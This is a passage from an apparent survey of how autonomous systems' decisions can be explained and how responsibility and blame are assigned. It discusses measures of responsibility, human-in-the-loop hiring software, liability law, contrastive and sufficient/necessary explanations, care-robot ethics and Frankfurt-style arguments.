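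The median correlation with participants' ratings was 0.61 for Chockler and Halpern's measure, 0.46 for the counterfactual model and 0.42 for the matching model. Chockler and Halpern's measure fit best for 52 participants, and the matching model fit best for the other 17. Participants tended to blame players more for larger errors, even when the rules made the exact size irrelevant. Gerstenberg and Lagnado suspect that a weighted version of Chockler and Halpern's measure would do better.

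People assigning blame attend to the smallest number of changes, but Zultan, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2012) found in *Finding fault* that blame also depends on the number of ways in which a player could have made a difference. A player got more blame for a team's loss if a successful teammate had needed the player to succeed too than if that teammate could have stood in for the player.

These experiments are good evidence that the measure captures part of how people divide blame in simple games. They are weaker evidence that it identifies what a passenger wants to be told, because participants rated players and were not asked for an explanation.

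### What the agent knew

Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which takes account of what the agent knew. It is the average degree of responsibility the agent's action would have across the situations the agent considered possible beforehand, weighted by their probabilities. For example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, who dies. Only one marksman has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

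The degree of blame depends on whose knowledge is used to calculate it. If a doctor prescribes a drug without knowing that it can kill people with high blood pressure, and the patient dies, the doctor's degree of blame is 0. A lawyer might argue that the doctor should have read about the side effects and checked the patient's blood pressure, and relative to that knowledge the degree of blame is high. Chockler and Halpern can calculate either figure, but the court has to decide which one matters. They also concede that neither of their measures settles moral questions, which depend on intentions and on what else the agent could have done.

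*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) holds an agent morally responsible for an outcome if its action caused the outcome and it believed that some alternative would have made the outcome less likely. If no alternative would have done so, the agent is still responsible if it believed that another action would have left the outcome equally likely but been less likely to cause it. This covers a firing squad in which everyone has live bullets and is certain that the others will shoot. A marksman who held fire would not save the prisoner, but would not kill anyone either. Without this provision, nobody in the squad would be responsible for the death.

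Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility as the amount by which the action raised the probability of the outcome, compared with the best alternative, plus a weighted amount for any increase in the probability of causing it. Suppose two assassins shoot a victim at the same moment, and either bullet would have been fatal. One is known to be reliable and the other almost never shoots. To use invented figures, the reliable assassin thought there was a 10% chance the other would shoot, and so raised the probability of death from 0.1 to 1. The unreliable one thought there was a 90% chance the other would shoot, and so raised it from 0.9 to 1. Beckers's measure therefore gives the reliable assassin more responsibility, whereas Chockler and Halpern's gives each assassin 1/2. Beckers cites experiments by Kirfel and Lagnado in which people made the same kind of judgment.

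Beckers intends the definition to apply to AI systems, and assumes that a system controls its action whenever its program runs correctly. Porter and colleagues would disagree, since a program that runs correctly cannot act differently. The car in the driving example does not meet even Beckers's definition. It brakes because its rules leave no other option, and it has no beliefs about whether braking makes a collision more likely. An engineer who knew about the false alarms and left the detectors unchanged is a much better candidate for responsibility.

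### A person in the loop

One way to make sure somebody can answer for a decision is to have the system recommend and a person decide. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, argue that this often works only if the person has an explanation of the recommendation, ideally one that gives the system's reasons. In their example, Herbert, a human resources manager, uses hiring software that recommends rejecting an applicant, April, because the software is biased against Black women.

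If the software rejected April by itself, there might be nobody to blame. Many people helped build and install it, perhaps none of them could have foreseen this result, and it might even be the least biased system anyone could have made. April would then have nobody to hold to account, and the company would have less incentive to be careful.

Giving Herbert the final decision does not solve this problem by itself. Baum and colleagues appeal to the widely accepted view that people are morally responsible only for what they are in a position to know they are doing. Herbert knows he is rejecting April but can't tell that he is discriminating against her, so he is responsible for the rejection but not for the discrimination. An explanation could change this even if it never mentions race. If it cites April's college, hobbies and zip code, Herbert might notice that the college is historically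 Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black.

Herbert is in a worse position if his judgment differs from the software's recommendation. Suppose he has read the applications himself and put April in the top three, while the software has left her out. The software might be biased, or it might have detected that people with her qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert can't tell which, so either choice would be arbitrary. Even if he and the software usually agree, the recommendation can improve his decisions only when it differs from his own judgment, and that is when he most needs to know the reasons for it.

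Baum and colleagues use "reasons" to mean motivating reasons in the thin sense, the information that led to the recommendation. They want the explanation to include how strongly each piece of information counted and in which direction. Suppose Herbert learns only that the software would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. He can't tell whether the software counted the bribe against April or merely ignored her Yale degree because of it, and he might agree with one of these but not the other.

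The argument has limits, some of which Baum and colleagues concede. Herbert could sometimes rely on the software's track record instead of its reasons. The argument may also treat responsibility as too all-or-nothing. Herbert knows that even accredited software can be biased. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that this recommendation is discriminatory and follows it anyway, he is in a position like the marksmen's, and Chockler and Halpern's measure would give him a degree of blame of 1/10 for the discrimination. Lacking the software's reasons would then reduce his blame but not remove it.

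Driving is a harder case, because there may be no time to hand control to a person, let alone explain why. Baum and colleagues accept that if autonomous cars prove clearly safer than human drivers, it may be right to use them even though nobody is directly responsible for some of the accidents.

Putting a person in the loop can also produce a scapegoat. In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but was the only one to face criminal liability, even though Porter and colleagues describe the engineering failures as well documented. They use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for a wider failure, as the front of a car absorbs an impact. Baum and colleagues count it as an advantage that the person in the loop is easy to identify as a candidate for responsibility, which is what worries Porter and colleagues.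 But Baum and colleagues' argument also implies that someone who could not have known why the system made its recommendation is not fully to blame for following it.

### Explanations that move the blame

Explanations might also make it harder to hold the right people responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) focus on explanations that a system gives after making a decision. They draw on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's view that to blame someone is to respond to the reasons behind what they did. A system that seems to give its reasons may therefore seem like something people can blame. It may also seem more capable and intentional, and people blame agents more when they see them that way.

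People affected by the decision could also be blamed if an explanation suggests that they had control over the outcome, as Barocas and colleagues feared. Lima and colleagues add that designers have a motive to encourage both mistakes, because each distracts from their own part in the decision.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, three of the researchers who made this argument, later tested part of it in *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), and the results went against it. People's reactions to machines depended on whether they thought blame was a suitable response to the harm. Across three studies with 1,153 participants in total, whether the system was explainable made no difference to how much people blamed systems, developers or users. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that explanations make people blame the machine. The finding doesn't cover blame of the people a decision affects,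 so that worry remains open.

The argument also conflicts less with Baum and colleagues' argument than it first seems to, because an explanation can make Herbert more responsible without making April responsible for anything. Herbert gets his explanation before he decides and can act on it, while a rejected applicant like April gets one afterwards and often can't act on it.

Lima and colleagues would keep explanations, but they recommend models that people can understand directly, explanations that do not present the algorithm as an agent, tests with the people who will receive them, and regulation that prevents designers from escaping responsibility. The advice about wording is easy to follow. The car could say "The manufacturer's rules bar changing lane beside a cyclist" instead of "I didn't change lane because of the cyclist." Both tell the passenger that the car stayed in its lane because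 of the cyclist, but the first also makes clear whom to complain to.

### What courts need

Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger, in *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, set out what a court needs to know to decide what happened and who is liable when someone claims compensation. The claimant must generally show that the product was defective, if suing the producer, or that the user was at fault, if suing the user, and that this defect or fault caused the harm. A useful explanation helps to establish one of these facts.

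For a claim against the producer, an explanation might show that a sensor failed or that engineers had not trained the system for the conditions it met. The court may also want to know how often other systems of the same model fail, which no account of a single decision can show. For a claim against the user, it matters whether the user could have overridden the system and had enough information to know when to do so. Courts may therefore need accounts of the explanations that the system gave its user before and during the event, which Buiten and colleagues call second-order explanations.

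In the driving example, the cyclist answer would do little to help the injured passenger in court, although the cyclist scores 1. To show a defect, the passenger would want to know whether anything was in the road and, if not, why three detectors reported an obstacle and how often this happens in other cars.

A low responsibility score would not necessarily help a defendant either. Chockler and Halpern note that under a standard principle of American tort law, a wrongdoer's responsibility does not shrink because somebody else also caused the injury. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, each of them scores 1/2, but the owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy has no money. The makers of two faulty detectors could be in the same position.

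A court may not need a detailed explanation if it knows whether the producer tested the system properly for its surroundings and marketed it responsibly. Buiten and colleagues think producers should have to explain how they dealt with an AI system's unpredictability, and should not escape liability by claiming that nobody knows why it did what it did. They also suggest that courts could treat a product as defective partly because a more explainable design was available at reasonable cost.

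The law can also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. When Buiten and colleagues wrote, the EU was considering two proposals that would do this. The European Commission withdrew one, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. The other became the new Product Liability Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024 for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product and lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect, or a causal link to the harm, if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Under these rules, if a manufacturer could not explain why its detectors registered an obstacle on an empty road, that would hurt its case more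 than the passenger's.

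## Constrictiveness and the alternatives ruled out

In the driving example, the cyclist scores 1 for responsibility, but a passenger who hears only about the cyclist can still ask why the car didn't carry on, which was its first choice. The cyclist answer rules out only one alternative to braking, so it is less constrictive than the full answer, which rules out more. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020) use the word in a different sense in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*.

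### Actions that leave fewer choices

For Chen and colleagues, constrictiveness belongs to actions. An action is more constrictive if it leaves fewer choices for later. Their example is a robot that crosses a city map of 25 squares, some of which are dead ends. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was. At square 10 it can go east or south, and the paper calculates three things about this choice:

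- **Selectiveness** determines which squares need an explanation. A square is critical if the best and worst moves from it differ by more than a chosen threshold. From square 10, the expected distance to the destination is about 5.7 squares if the robot tries to go east and 9.7 if it tries to go south. The difference is 4 and the threshold is 0, so the square is critical.
- **Responsibility** is how much a move's expected distance exceeds the lowest one available, which gives 4 for south and 0 for east. This measures the size of a move's effect, and has little in common with Chockler and Halpern's measure except the name.
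- **Constrictiveness** comes from following every route the robot might take after the move and counting the options it would have at critical squares. Going east leaves four and going south leaves two. A higher count means a *less* constrictive move, although the paper calls the count the constrictiveness value.

Selectiveness determines where the robot explains itself, and the other two criteria provide the reason, for example that it went east because that route is the shortest or the most flexible. Constrictiveness also depends on selectiveness, since a higher threshold makes fewer squares critical and can lower the counts.

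Chen and colleagues asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rate seven kinds of explanation for routes on larger maps. Adding the flexibility reason to a bare statement of the move improved understanding but had almost no effect on trust, while adding the shortest-route reason improved both. Given a choice, 48% preferred the flexibility explanation and 32% the bare statement. Chen and colleagues suspect that flexibility inspired less trust because it is less directly connected to reaching the destination. This seems likely, because the participants saw a finished route on a map that was not going to change.

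Keeping options open is one of many possible reasons for an action. A robot could also explain that it went east because the road south was closed, which rules out going south without mentioning flexibility.

### Sufficient and necessary explanations

In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) provide definitions that can be used to state exactly which alternatives an explanation rules out, although their purpose is to analyse failures. They treat a scene as a set of elements, such as obstacles on a track, and consider what would happen if some were missing.

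Let V be the set of all elements in the original scene. A subset S of V is a sufficient explanation of an outcome if adding only S to an empty scene produces the same outcome, and adding any smaller part of S does not. A subset N is a necessary explanation if removing N from V changes the outcome, and removing any smaller part of N does not.

In the driving example, the elements are the three detector reports and the cyclist. The camera's report alone closes off nothing. Any two reports close off carrying on and the cyclist closes off changing lane, so two reports and the cyclist make a smallest sufficient set. There are three such sets, and four smallest sets whose removal would have prevented the braking:

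| Sufficient explanations | Necessary explanations |
|---|---|
| Camera, radar, cyclist | Cyclist |
| Camera, lidar, cyclist | Camera, radar |
| Radar, lidar, cyclist | Camera, lidar |
| | Radar, lidar |

Each necessary set shares at least one member with every sufficient set, because a change that prevents the braking must block all three ways of producing it. The full answer is that all three sufficient sets include a cyclist and at least two detectors. No explanation of this decision can be more constrictive. The cyclist answer is a necessary explanation and much shorter, but it rules out only one of the two alternatives.

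Yaacov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. The car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing only obstacle 3 doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, although these two obstacles alone would not have caused it. Removing obstacle 6 would also work, but that is hardly informative, because the car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there.

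An engineer who wants to reproduce the hard braking on a test track needs a sufficient explanation, which lists what to set up, while one who wants to prevent it needs a necessary explanation. A necessary explanation is not a recommendation, though. Switching off two detectors would have prevented the braking, but doing so would be dangerous if there was something in the road.

The definitions also have two gaps. First, Yaacov and colleagues describe a sufficient set as producing the failure even if everything else changes, but their formal test only covers removing everything else. The two can differ for a neural network, since an extra obstacle might make the car steer away earlier and miss obstacle 6, but not in the driving example, where further reports can only rule out more manoeuvres. Second, the outcome counts as changed if the car no longer fails *in the same way*, so a set of obstacles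 could pass the test of necessity even if the car would hit something else without them.

### Finding the sets by simulation

Searching for these explanations can take a long time. If a track has 19 obstacles and one has to stay, there are about 262,000 sets to consider removing, and each test requires a run of the simulator. The algorithm in the paper shortens the search for a necessary explanation by first estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility:

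1. It removes random groups of obstacles, reruns the simulation each time, and keeps the groups whose removal changed the outcome.
2. It discards any group that contains a smaller successful group. It then scores each obstacle as 1 divided by the size of the smallest remaining group it belongs to.
3. It returns to the original scene and removes obstacles in order of their scores until the outcome changes.
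4. It looks for a smaller set among the obstacles it removed.

The scores affect only the order of the search. The algorithm will find a necessary explanation even if the scores are wrong, provided that clearing the track would have prevented the crash.

Yaacov and colleagues tested the algorithm on 15 track configurations in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each. They did not let it remove the obstacle that the car had hit. The algorithm needed fewer simulation runs than an exhaustive search in every comparison, but the reduction varied a lot. On one track with 18 obstacles it needed 60 runs instead of 264, while on another with 19 it needed 324 instead of 340.

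They also used the explanations to find similar scenes in which the car does not crash. Their method used a third of its runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to move only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, an earlier method that learns from past runs which scenes the car can handle. In the simpler simulator, their method and random changes both had a 100% success rate, but their method changed the scene less. On one track, its average distance from the original scene was 0.34, compared with 0.62 for DeCaF and 1.43 for random changes. In the more realistic simulator, their method had the highest success rate, although it sometimes failed.

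These are good results for debugging. They are weaker evidence that the method can explain a decision to a passenger, because it treats the neural network as a black box. It can show that obstacles 1 and 3 made the difference, but not what was wrong with steering around them. A sufficient explanation can guarantee an outcome without giving a reason against any of the alternatives.

### Physics, rules and values

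An agent might reject an alternative because it was impossible, forbidden or worse than the option it chose. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) similarly distinguishes three limits on what an agent does. Physical constraints cannot be broken, so a car cannot drive through a concrete barrier. Norms, such as traffic rules, permit, require or prohibit actions, but an agent can break them and may face a penalty. An agent uses its value system to weigh costs, benefits and risks, for example when the safest route is also the slowest.

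Each limit supports a different answer to "why didn't you do that instead?" and is open to a different objection. One can dispute a claim that the alternative was impossible by examining the machine. If a rule excluded the alternative, one can ask whether the rule applied and whether there should have been an exception, as there was for Langley's driver with the dying friend. If the alternative was merely worse, one can ask how much worse it was, and for whom.

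In the driving example, only the car's rules exclude the alternatives. The car was physically able either to change lane or to carry on. Its program can't break the rules, but only because its engineers designed it that way. "The car couldn't change lane" would therefore be misleading, and "the car's rules don't allow it to change lane beside a cyclist" would be better.

Several limits can exclude the same alternative. If the steering had jammed while the cyclist was alongside, changing lane would have been both impossible and forbidden. "The steering jammed" would be a true explanation of why the car stayed in its lane, and would rule out the alternative completely. But it would wrongly suggest that a car with working steering would have moved over. Neither fact is a necessary explanation by itself, because removing either one leaves the other in place. If the passenger wants to know what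 the car will do next time, the explanation should mention the rule.

### An ethical argument against each alternative

*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes a care robot that can give ethical reasons for rejecting an action. The robot can charge its battery, remind a patient to take medication, try to engage a patient who has not moved for some time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go and wait for a task. It scores each action on seven duties, with positive numbers for satisfying a duty and negative numbers for violating it.

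In the main example, the robot's battery is full and the patient has refused medication after a reminder. These are the scores for four of the actions. All four score 0 on the other three duties.

| Action | Stay ready for work | Minimise harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Wait for a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
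| Charge the battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot uses a principle that a learning program derived from ethicists' judgments about pairs of actions, rather than adding up the scores. The principle has ten clauses, and one action is preferable to another if it satisfies any of them. One clause requires an action to score at least 1 higher on minimising harm, no lower on preventing immobility, at most 1 lower on honouring commitments and at most 2 lower on doing good. Warning the patient satisfies this clause compared with charging, because it scores 2 higher on minimising harm and no lower on the other three duties. The clause allows it to score lower on staying ready and on respecting autonomy.

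Liao and colleagues turn these comparisons into arguments that attack each other. The argument for charging is that it satisfies a duty. Three arguments attack it, because warning, notifying and waiting are all preferable to charging. But warning is also preferable to notifying and waiting, which defeats two of the three attackers. The remaining attack explains why the robot did not charge its battery. Warning the patient reduces harm, which matters more than staying ready for work, even though a warning intrudes on the patient's autonomy. The explanation leaves out doing good because warning and charging both score −1 on it.

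The robot can also explain which information it accepted as true. In a second example, its sensors indicate that the battery is both low and fully charged. The robot also detects that the battery is abnormal, so it rejects the full-charge reading. Charging then scores 2 for readiness instead of 1, but warning the patient is still preferable. A relative would learn from the explanation that the robot would not have neglected the patient to recharge, at least in this situation.

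This is more informative than a sufficient set of facts because it gives a reason against the rejected action and the downside of following that reason. But the definition of a rejected action leaves out some alternatives. Reminding the patient again satisfies no duty, so the system constructs no argument for it and there is nothing to attack, although a second reminder is probably the first alternative a nurse would ask about. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (2022) describes a possible remedy, in which users suggest changes to a robot's plan and receive an explanation comparing the two plans.

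The explanation also doesn't go beyond the clause. Someone who asks why preventing harm should outweigh autonomy would want to see the ethicists' judgments, but Liao and colleagues leave connecting the clauses to those judgments for future work.

### Whether having no alternative justifies an action

Ruling out the alternatives justifies an action only if the list of options is complete, every exclusion is legitimate, and at least one option is permissible. All three conditions must hold, for example, when an explanation argues that an autonomous car was permitted to brake hard because it had to do something and every other option was wrong.

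The car's list of three manoeuvres does not include braking gently. The statement in the full answer that "only braking hard was left" is therefore true of the program's options but not of everything a car can do. If braking gently would have been enough, the car braked too hard, however many alternatives its rules excluded. Asking about more alternatives may not reveal this. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans through Model Restrictions*, by Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, describes a method that lets users ask a series of contrastive questions and answers each by solving a more restricted version of the planning problem. This helps users discover the constraints behind a plan, but adding restrictions cannot produce an option that the original problem left out.

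The option left after the others are ruled out may also be wrong. No rule forbids braking hard, but perhaps only because nobody considered the car behind. Some philosophers think there are real moral dilemmas, in which every option is wrong. In such a case, ruling out the other options would show only that the agent faced a dilemma.

People who say they had no alternative may also be offering either a justification or an excuse. A captain who throws cargo overboard to save a ship in a storm could have kept the cargo and let the ship sink. The captain means that there was no *acceptable* alternative, and is offering a justification, a claim to have done the right thing. A driver whose steering locks without warning and who hits a parked car had no alternative at all. The driver has an excuse, because hitting the car was not right but the driver is not to blame. Physical limits tend to provide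 excuses, and values tend to provide justifications. A rule can provide a justification if there are good reasons behind it. The rule about cyclists may well have good reasons behind it, since changing lane could injure a cyclist.

### Frankfurt's argument

Even as an excuse, a lack of alternatives is weaker than it seems. Harry Frankfurt's "Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility" (1969) argues that a person can be responsible for an action they could not have avoided. In his example, Black wants Jones to do something and can make him do it, but will intervene only if Jones is about to decide otherwise. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

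Robert Kane and David Widerker developed a well-known objection about how Black could know what Jones is about to decide. If an earlier sign guarantees the decision, the example assumes that something beforehand determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not accept that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still have decided otherwise. Philosophers have designed many more elaborate examples in reply but still disagree about whether any of them works.

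Frankfurt thought that a lack of alternatives excuses someone only if it is the whole reason they acted. The same test is useful for explanations. In the driving example, the car ranks braking hard last, so it brakes hard only because its rules exclude the other two manoeuvres. A more cautious car might rank braking hard first whenever any detector reports an obstacle. With the same reports and the same cyclist, "only braking hard was left" would still be true, but this car would have braked hard even if the other two manoeuvres had been allowed. The exclusions would be like Black in Frankfurt's example, who would have forced the outcome but did not need to.

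Porter and colleagues deny that AI systems can be morally responsible, partly because they cannot choose to act otherwise. If Frankfurt is right, that inability does not by itself rule out responsibility. It doesn't follow that the car is responsible for anything, since it also doesn't understand what it is doing.

### The car that followed too closely

Sometimes an agent lacks alternatives because of something it did earlier. Suppose a self-driving car is following ten metres behind a lorry on a motorway when the lorry hits a fallen tree and stops dead. There is a wall on one side and a coach on the other. The car brakes as hard as it can and hits the lorry. A sufficient explanation of the collision could cite the lorry, the wall, the coach and the distance, and every alternative would be physically impossible, even though the car should not have been following so closely.

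Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2023), in *Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning*, provide definitions that show how much depends on when the account begins. In their model, several agents carry out plans at the same time:

- An agent is actively responsible for an outcome if its plan guarantees it, whatever the others do.
- It is passively responsible if it could have prevented the outcome, given what the others did.
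- It is contributively responsible if it belongs to a group whose plans guarantee the outcome, and the rest of the group's plans would not have guaranteed it.

For example, two cars enter a junction together and collide. Each is passively responsible, because it could have prevented the collision by waiting, but neither is actively responsible, because the other could have done the same.

None of these definitions applies to an inevitable outcome, meaning one that happens under every combination of plans from the starting point. If the account of the motorway collision starts when the lorry has stopped, the collision is inevitable and nobody is responsible. If it starts a minute earlier, the car could have dropped back, so it is passively responsible. Parker and colleagues prove that at least one agent is contributively responsible for any outcome that was not inevitable. The choice of starting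 point can therefore decide whether anyone is responsible, and a manufacturer would have an obvious reason to choose a late one.

Miller points out that an explanation of one agent's behaviour could focus on undoing that agent's own actions rather than other agents', which suggests where to look for a better starting point. Undoing the car's decision to follow so closely identifies what the car did wrong, whereas undoing the lorry's stop or the coach's position reveals little about how the car drives.

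That decision was also constrictive in Chen and colleagues' sense, because it reduced the choices the car would have later. The more constrictive an agent's earlier actions were, the easier it is to explain a later decision by ruling out every alternative, and the less that explanation defends the agent. American criminal law has a similar principle. Under the Model Penal Code, a set of model statutes from 1962, people who recklessly or negligently created an emergency cannot plead necessity against a charge for which recklessness or negligence is enough.

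Parker and colleagues want agents to use responsibility when they plan, before anything goes wrong. They prove that if every agent chooses a plan that cannot leave it passively responsible for a failure, the failure will happen only if it was inevitable. The agents do not need to communicate. A car that planned this way would keep its distance from lorries where it could.

### Reasons that leave more than one option

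Sometimes no honest explanation can rule out every alternative. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that weighing the reasons for different actions does not always favour a single action. Kozlovski criticises a framework for keeping AI systems under meaningful human control, which grew out of the debate about autonomous weapons. The framework requires a system to respond to the relevant human moral reasons by identifying them, weighing them and acting on the result. It also requires at least one person to understand what the system can do and recognise their own responsibility for its behaviour. Kozlovski thinks cases where reasons leave the choice open are a problem for both requirements.

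In Kozlovski's version of the example, Herbert, the human resources manager, hires Abigail and rejects April. To extend it, suppose that Abigail has more experience, April has better qualifications, and neither advantage outweighs the other. Herbert can explain why he rejected the other 50 applicants and what is good about Abigail, but he cannot give a reason that rules out April, because there isn't one. If he gives one anyway, he is exaggerating how much experience matters.

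This makes constrictiveness a poor goal in itself. A system rewarded for ruling out alternatives would have an incentive to present every close decision as forced. An action can be permissible without being the only permissible one, so choosing Abigail can be justified even though choosing April would have been too.

Such cases may be common. *Beyond Rationalism*, a paper on how reasons explain action, discusses Joseph Raz's view that people's reasons typically leave them with several options. Raz concludes that what people take to be their reasons cannot fully explain what they do. In his view, reasons narrow the options, and the will, the ability to choose and carry out actions, selects from those that remain.

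When a machine's principles do not settle a choice, it needs some other way to select an action, and engineers can usually find out what that is. Liao and colleagues describe a care robot that can recognise a tie, in which one clause of its principle favours the first of two actions and another favours the second. They say that there is then no ethical justification for choosing one over the other. Their system distinguishes actions that belong to every acceptable set of arguments from those that belong only to some, so it could show a nurse whether the robot's action was the only acceptable one.

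A random number or the order of a list may break the tie. This would be an explanatory reason in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's sense, one that explains an action without justifying it, but it is still worth disclosing. If Herbert's software lists equally good applicants alphabetically and he always takes the first, Abigail will beat April every time, and an explanation that mentions only Abigail's experience won't show why.

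## Whether the stated reasons justify the action

An explanation can be short, name the cause that made the most difference and rule out every alternative even when the action was wrong. People who ask why a system acted often want to know whether it acted rightly, so on one view, a good explanation lets them judge this.

In the driving example, only the safety answer gives a normative reason: braking hard is the safest thing to do when there may be something in the road. If that is true, it helps justify the braking, even though the car's program never worked out which manoeuvre was safest. The full answer doesn't include a claim that braking was right, but a passenger who can drive can use it to form an opinion, for example that reports from two detectors are enough to act on, or that the cyclist had left plenty of room.

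### What an explanation must contain

Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, argues that people need surprisingly little information to judge an automated decision. Many explanations of neural networks are simplified models that leave out most of the network's workings, and critics consider them deficient for that reason. Zerilli's defence of them has five premises:

1. When a machine takes over a human role, such as assessing prisoners for parole, its explanations should meet the same standard as a human's, unless there is a particular reason to treat it differently.
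2. For human decisions, people usually accept explanations in terms of beliefs and goals. When a council bans tall buildings, nobody scans the councillors' brains. People want to know the two or three considerations that weighed with the majority.
3. These explanations work because they are brief enough to understand and because they help people predict what the decision-maker would do in other cases. Prediction matters because a stated reason explains a decision only if it was really operative, and successful predictions are evidence that it was.
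4. One can describe a machine-learning system as having beliefs and goals, or something that plays the same part, if this makes its behaviour easier to predict.
5. Existing techniques can produce such descriptions.

The conclusion is that an explanation which is brief and predicts accurately is often enough for judging whether an automated decision was justified.

The fourth premise comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who calls this way of describing things the intentional stance. His favourite example is a chess computer. The easiest way to predict its next move is to treat it as a rational player that knows the rules and wants to win. Zerilli applies the idea to a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose it has learned to class prisoners as high risk if they are over 21 and their offence rates above 8 on a ten-point scale of seriousness, and all others as low risk.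 Anyone who knows this can predict that an 18-year-old with an offence rated 7 will get a low score, and can also object to the rule. If the network instead associated criminality with Hispanic heritage and with having a sibling convicted for picketing, a prisoner could challenge the score in court without knowing anything about the network's layers.

Zerilli supports the fifth premise with the example of a network that learned to tell wolves from huskies. LIME, an explanation tool that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour around a single case, revealed that the network was relying on snow in the background. Snow is not a feature of wolves, so the reason is a bad one, and a reader can see this from the explanation alone.

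Zerilli concedes that these explanations do not themselves justify a decision. They let someone who already knows the norms of chess, sentencing or lending assess it, though sometimes even that person needs more information. One system associated asthma with a better chance of recovering from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat patients with asthma more aggressively. It would therefore be dangerous to conclude that these patients need less care. A doctor who knew only of this association could not tell whether to follow the system's advice. When nobody can explain a correlation, a detailed account of the system may not help either.

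The first premise seems reasonable as a starting point, and Zerilli adds that human brains are as opaque as neural networks. But people can question a councillor further and vote against one who gives poor answers. A network may also apply the same bad rule to thousands of prisoners before anybody notices, which is a reason to hold its explanations to a higher standard.

The third premise is weaker, because a false reason can predict well. Zerilli discusses a model that scores prisoners by age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in most data. An explanation that cited race might predict the scores accurately even though race was not an input. Zerilli calls such an explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable, because it reflects a real pattern. For a prisoner who wants to appeal, however, the use of race and the use of facts that correlate with race are different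 complaints and call for different remedies. There is also no agreed standard for how accurately an explanation must predict. Zerilli proposes that it should predict at least as well as human explanations do, but admits that it may be impossible to measure how well human explanations predict.

Prediction is still a useful test. The full answer passes it, but the camera answer fails, because a passenger who heard only that the camera had reported an obstacle would wrongly expect the car to brake hard every time that happened.

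### Justifying a decision without explaining it

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) treat justification as a separate aim from explanation. They think tools such as LIME cannot provide the motivating reasons they are supposed to provide, but people can often give normative reasons for a decision without knowing how the model reached it.

An accurate explanation can leave open whether an action was right, as one of their examples shows. John thinks he may have caught a disease that spreads through blood. He donates blood because the transfusion service will test it and tell him the result, which is less trouble than going to the doctor. This fully explains what he did, but he should not have done it, because he put other people at risk when a doctor could have given him the same information.

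A decision can also be justified by its stated reasons even if something else motivated it. An American appeal judge reviewing a trial judge's decision asks whether the stated reasons are sound. It doesn't matter if the trial judge is a former prosecutor who privately favours the police.

Suppose a computer model decides who gets a donated kidney, and a patient called Tom wants to know why he is 57th in a queue of 100. For Babic and colleagues, the answer should compare Tom with the other patients on how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how long he would live afterwards. It should also respect moral limits, such as a rule that race must never count. In an extreme version, the first 50 places go to white patients in their fifties who are in poor health, and the last 50 go to healthy Black patients in their twenties, including Tom. It is hard to see what could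 justify this order. Even if it came from a fair lottery, a lottery seems a bad way to allocate kidneys in ordinary circumstances, though it might be acceptable for scarce vaccines in an emergency.

Babic and colleagues doubt that machines should produce these justifications. A model can learn what most people prefer, but majorities have approved of terrible things, including slavery. People have to choose the principles and defend them.

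The case of John is convincing, but it doesn't show that one can pursue justification without explanation. The rule that race must never count restricts what goes into the decision. If the queue were less lopsided, a model that used race and one that ignored it might both put Tom in 57th place, but he would have a complaint only against the one that used race.

Another example from Babic and colleagues has the same implication. A hospital treats the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak, and Black patients are four times as likely as white patients to be refused treatment. The policy may be defensible if the white patients really are sicker, but it probably isn't if the hospital's measure fails to detect sickness in Black patients. The hospital can't tell which is true without finding out how it reached its decisions. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that even the appeal judge would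 want to know if the trial judge had taken a bribe.

### Explaining a robot's ethical principles

Although machines may be poor at choosing moral principles, they can apply a principle that somebody has chosen and report the result. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* describes a program that does this for a robot's plans. Its designers give every action and every fact about the world a number, which is negative for bad things and positive for good ones. The program can then apply any of three principles:

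- **Deontology**, in a narrow sense, permits a plan if it contains no action that is bad in itself.
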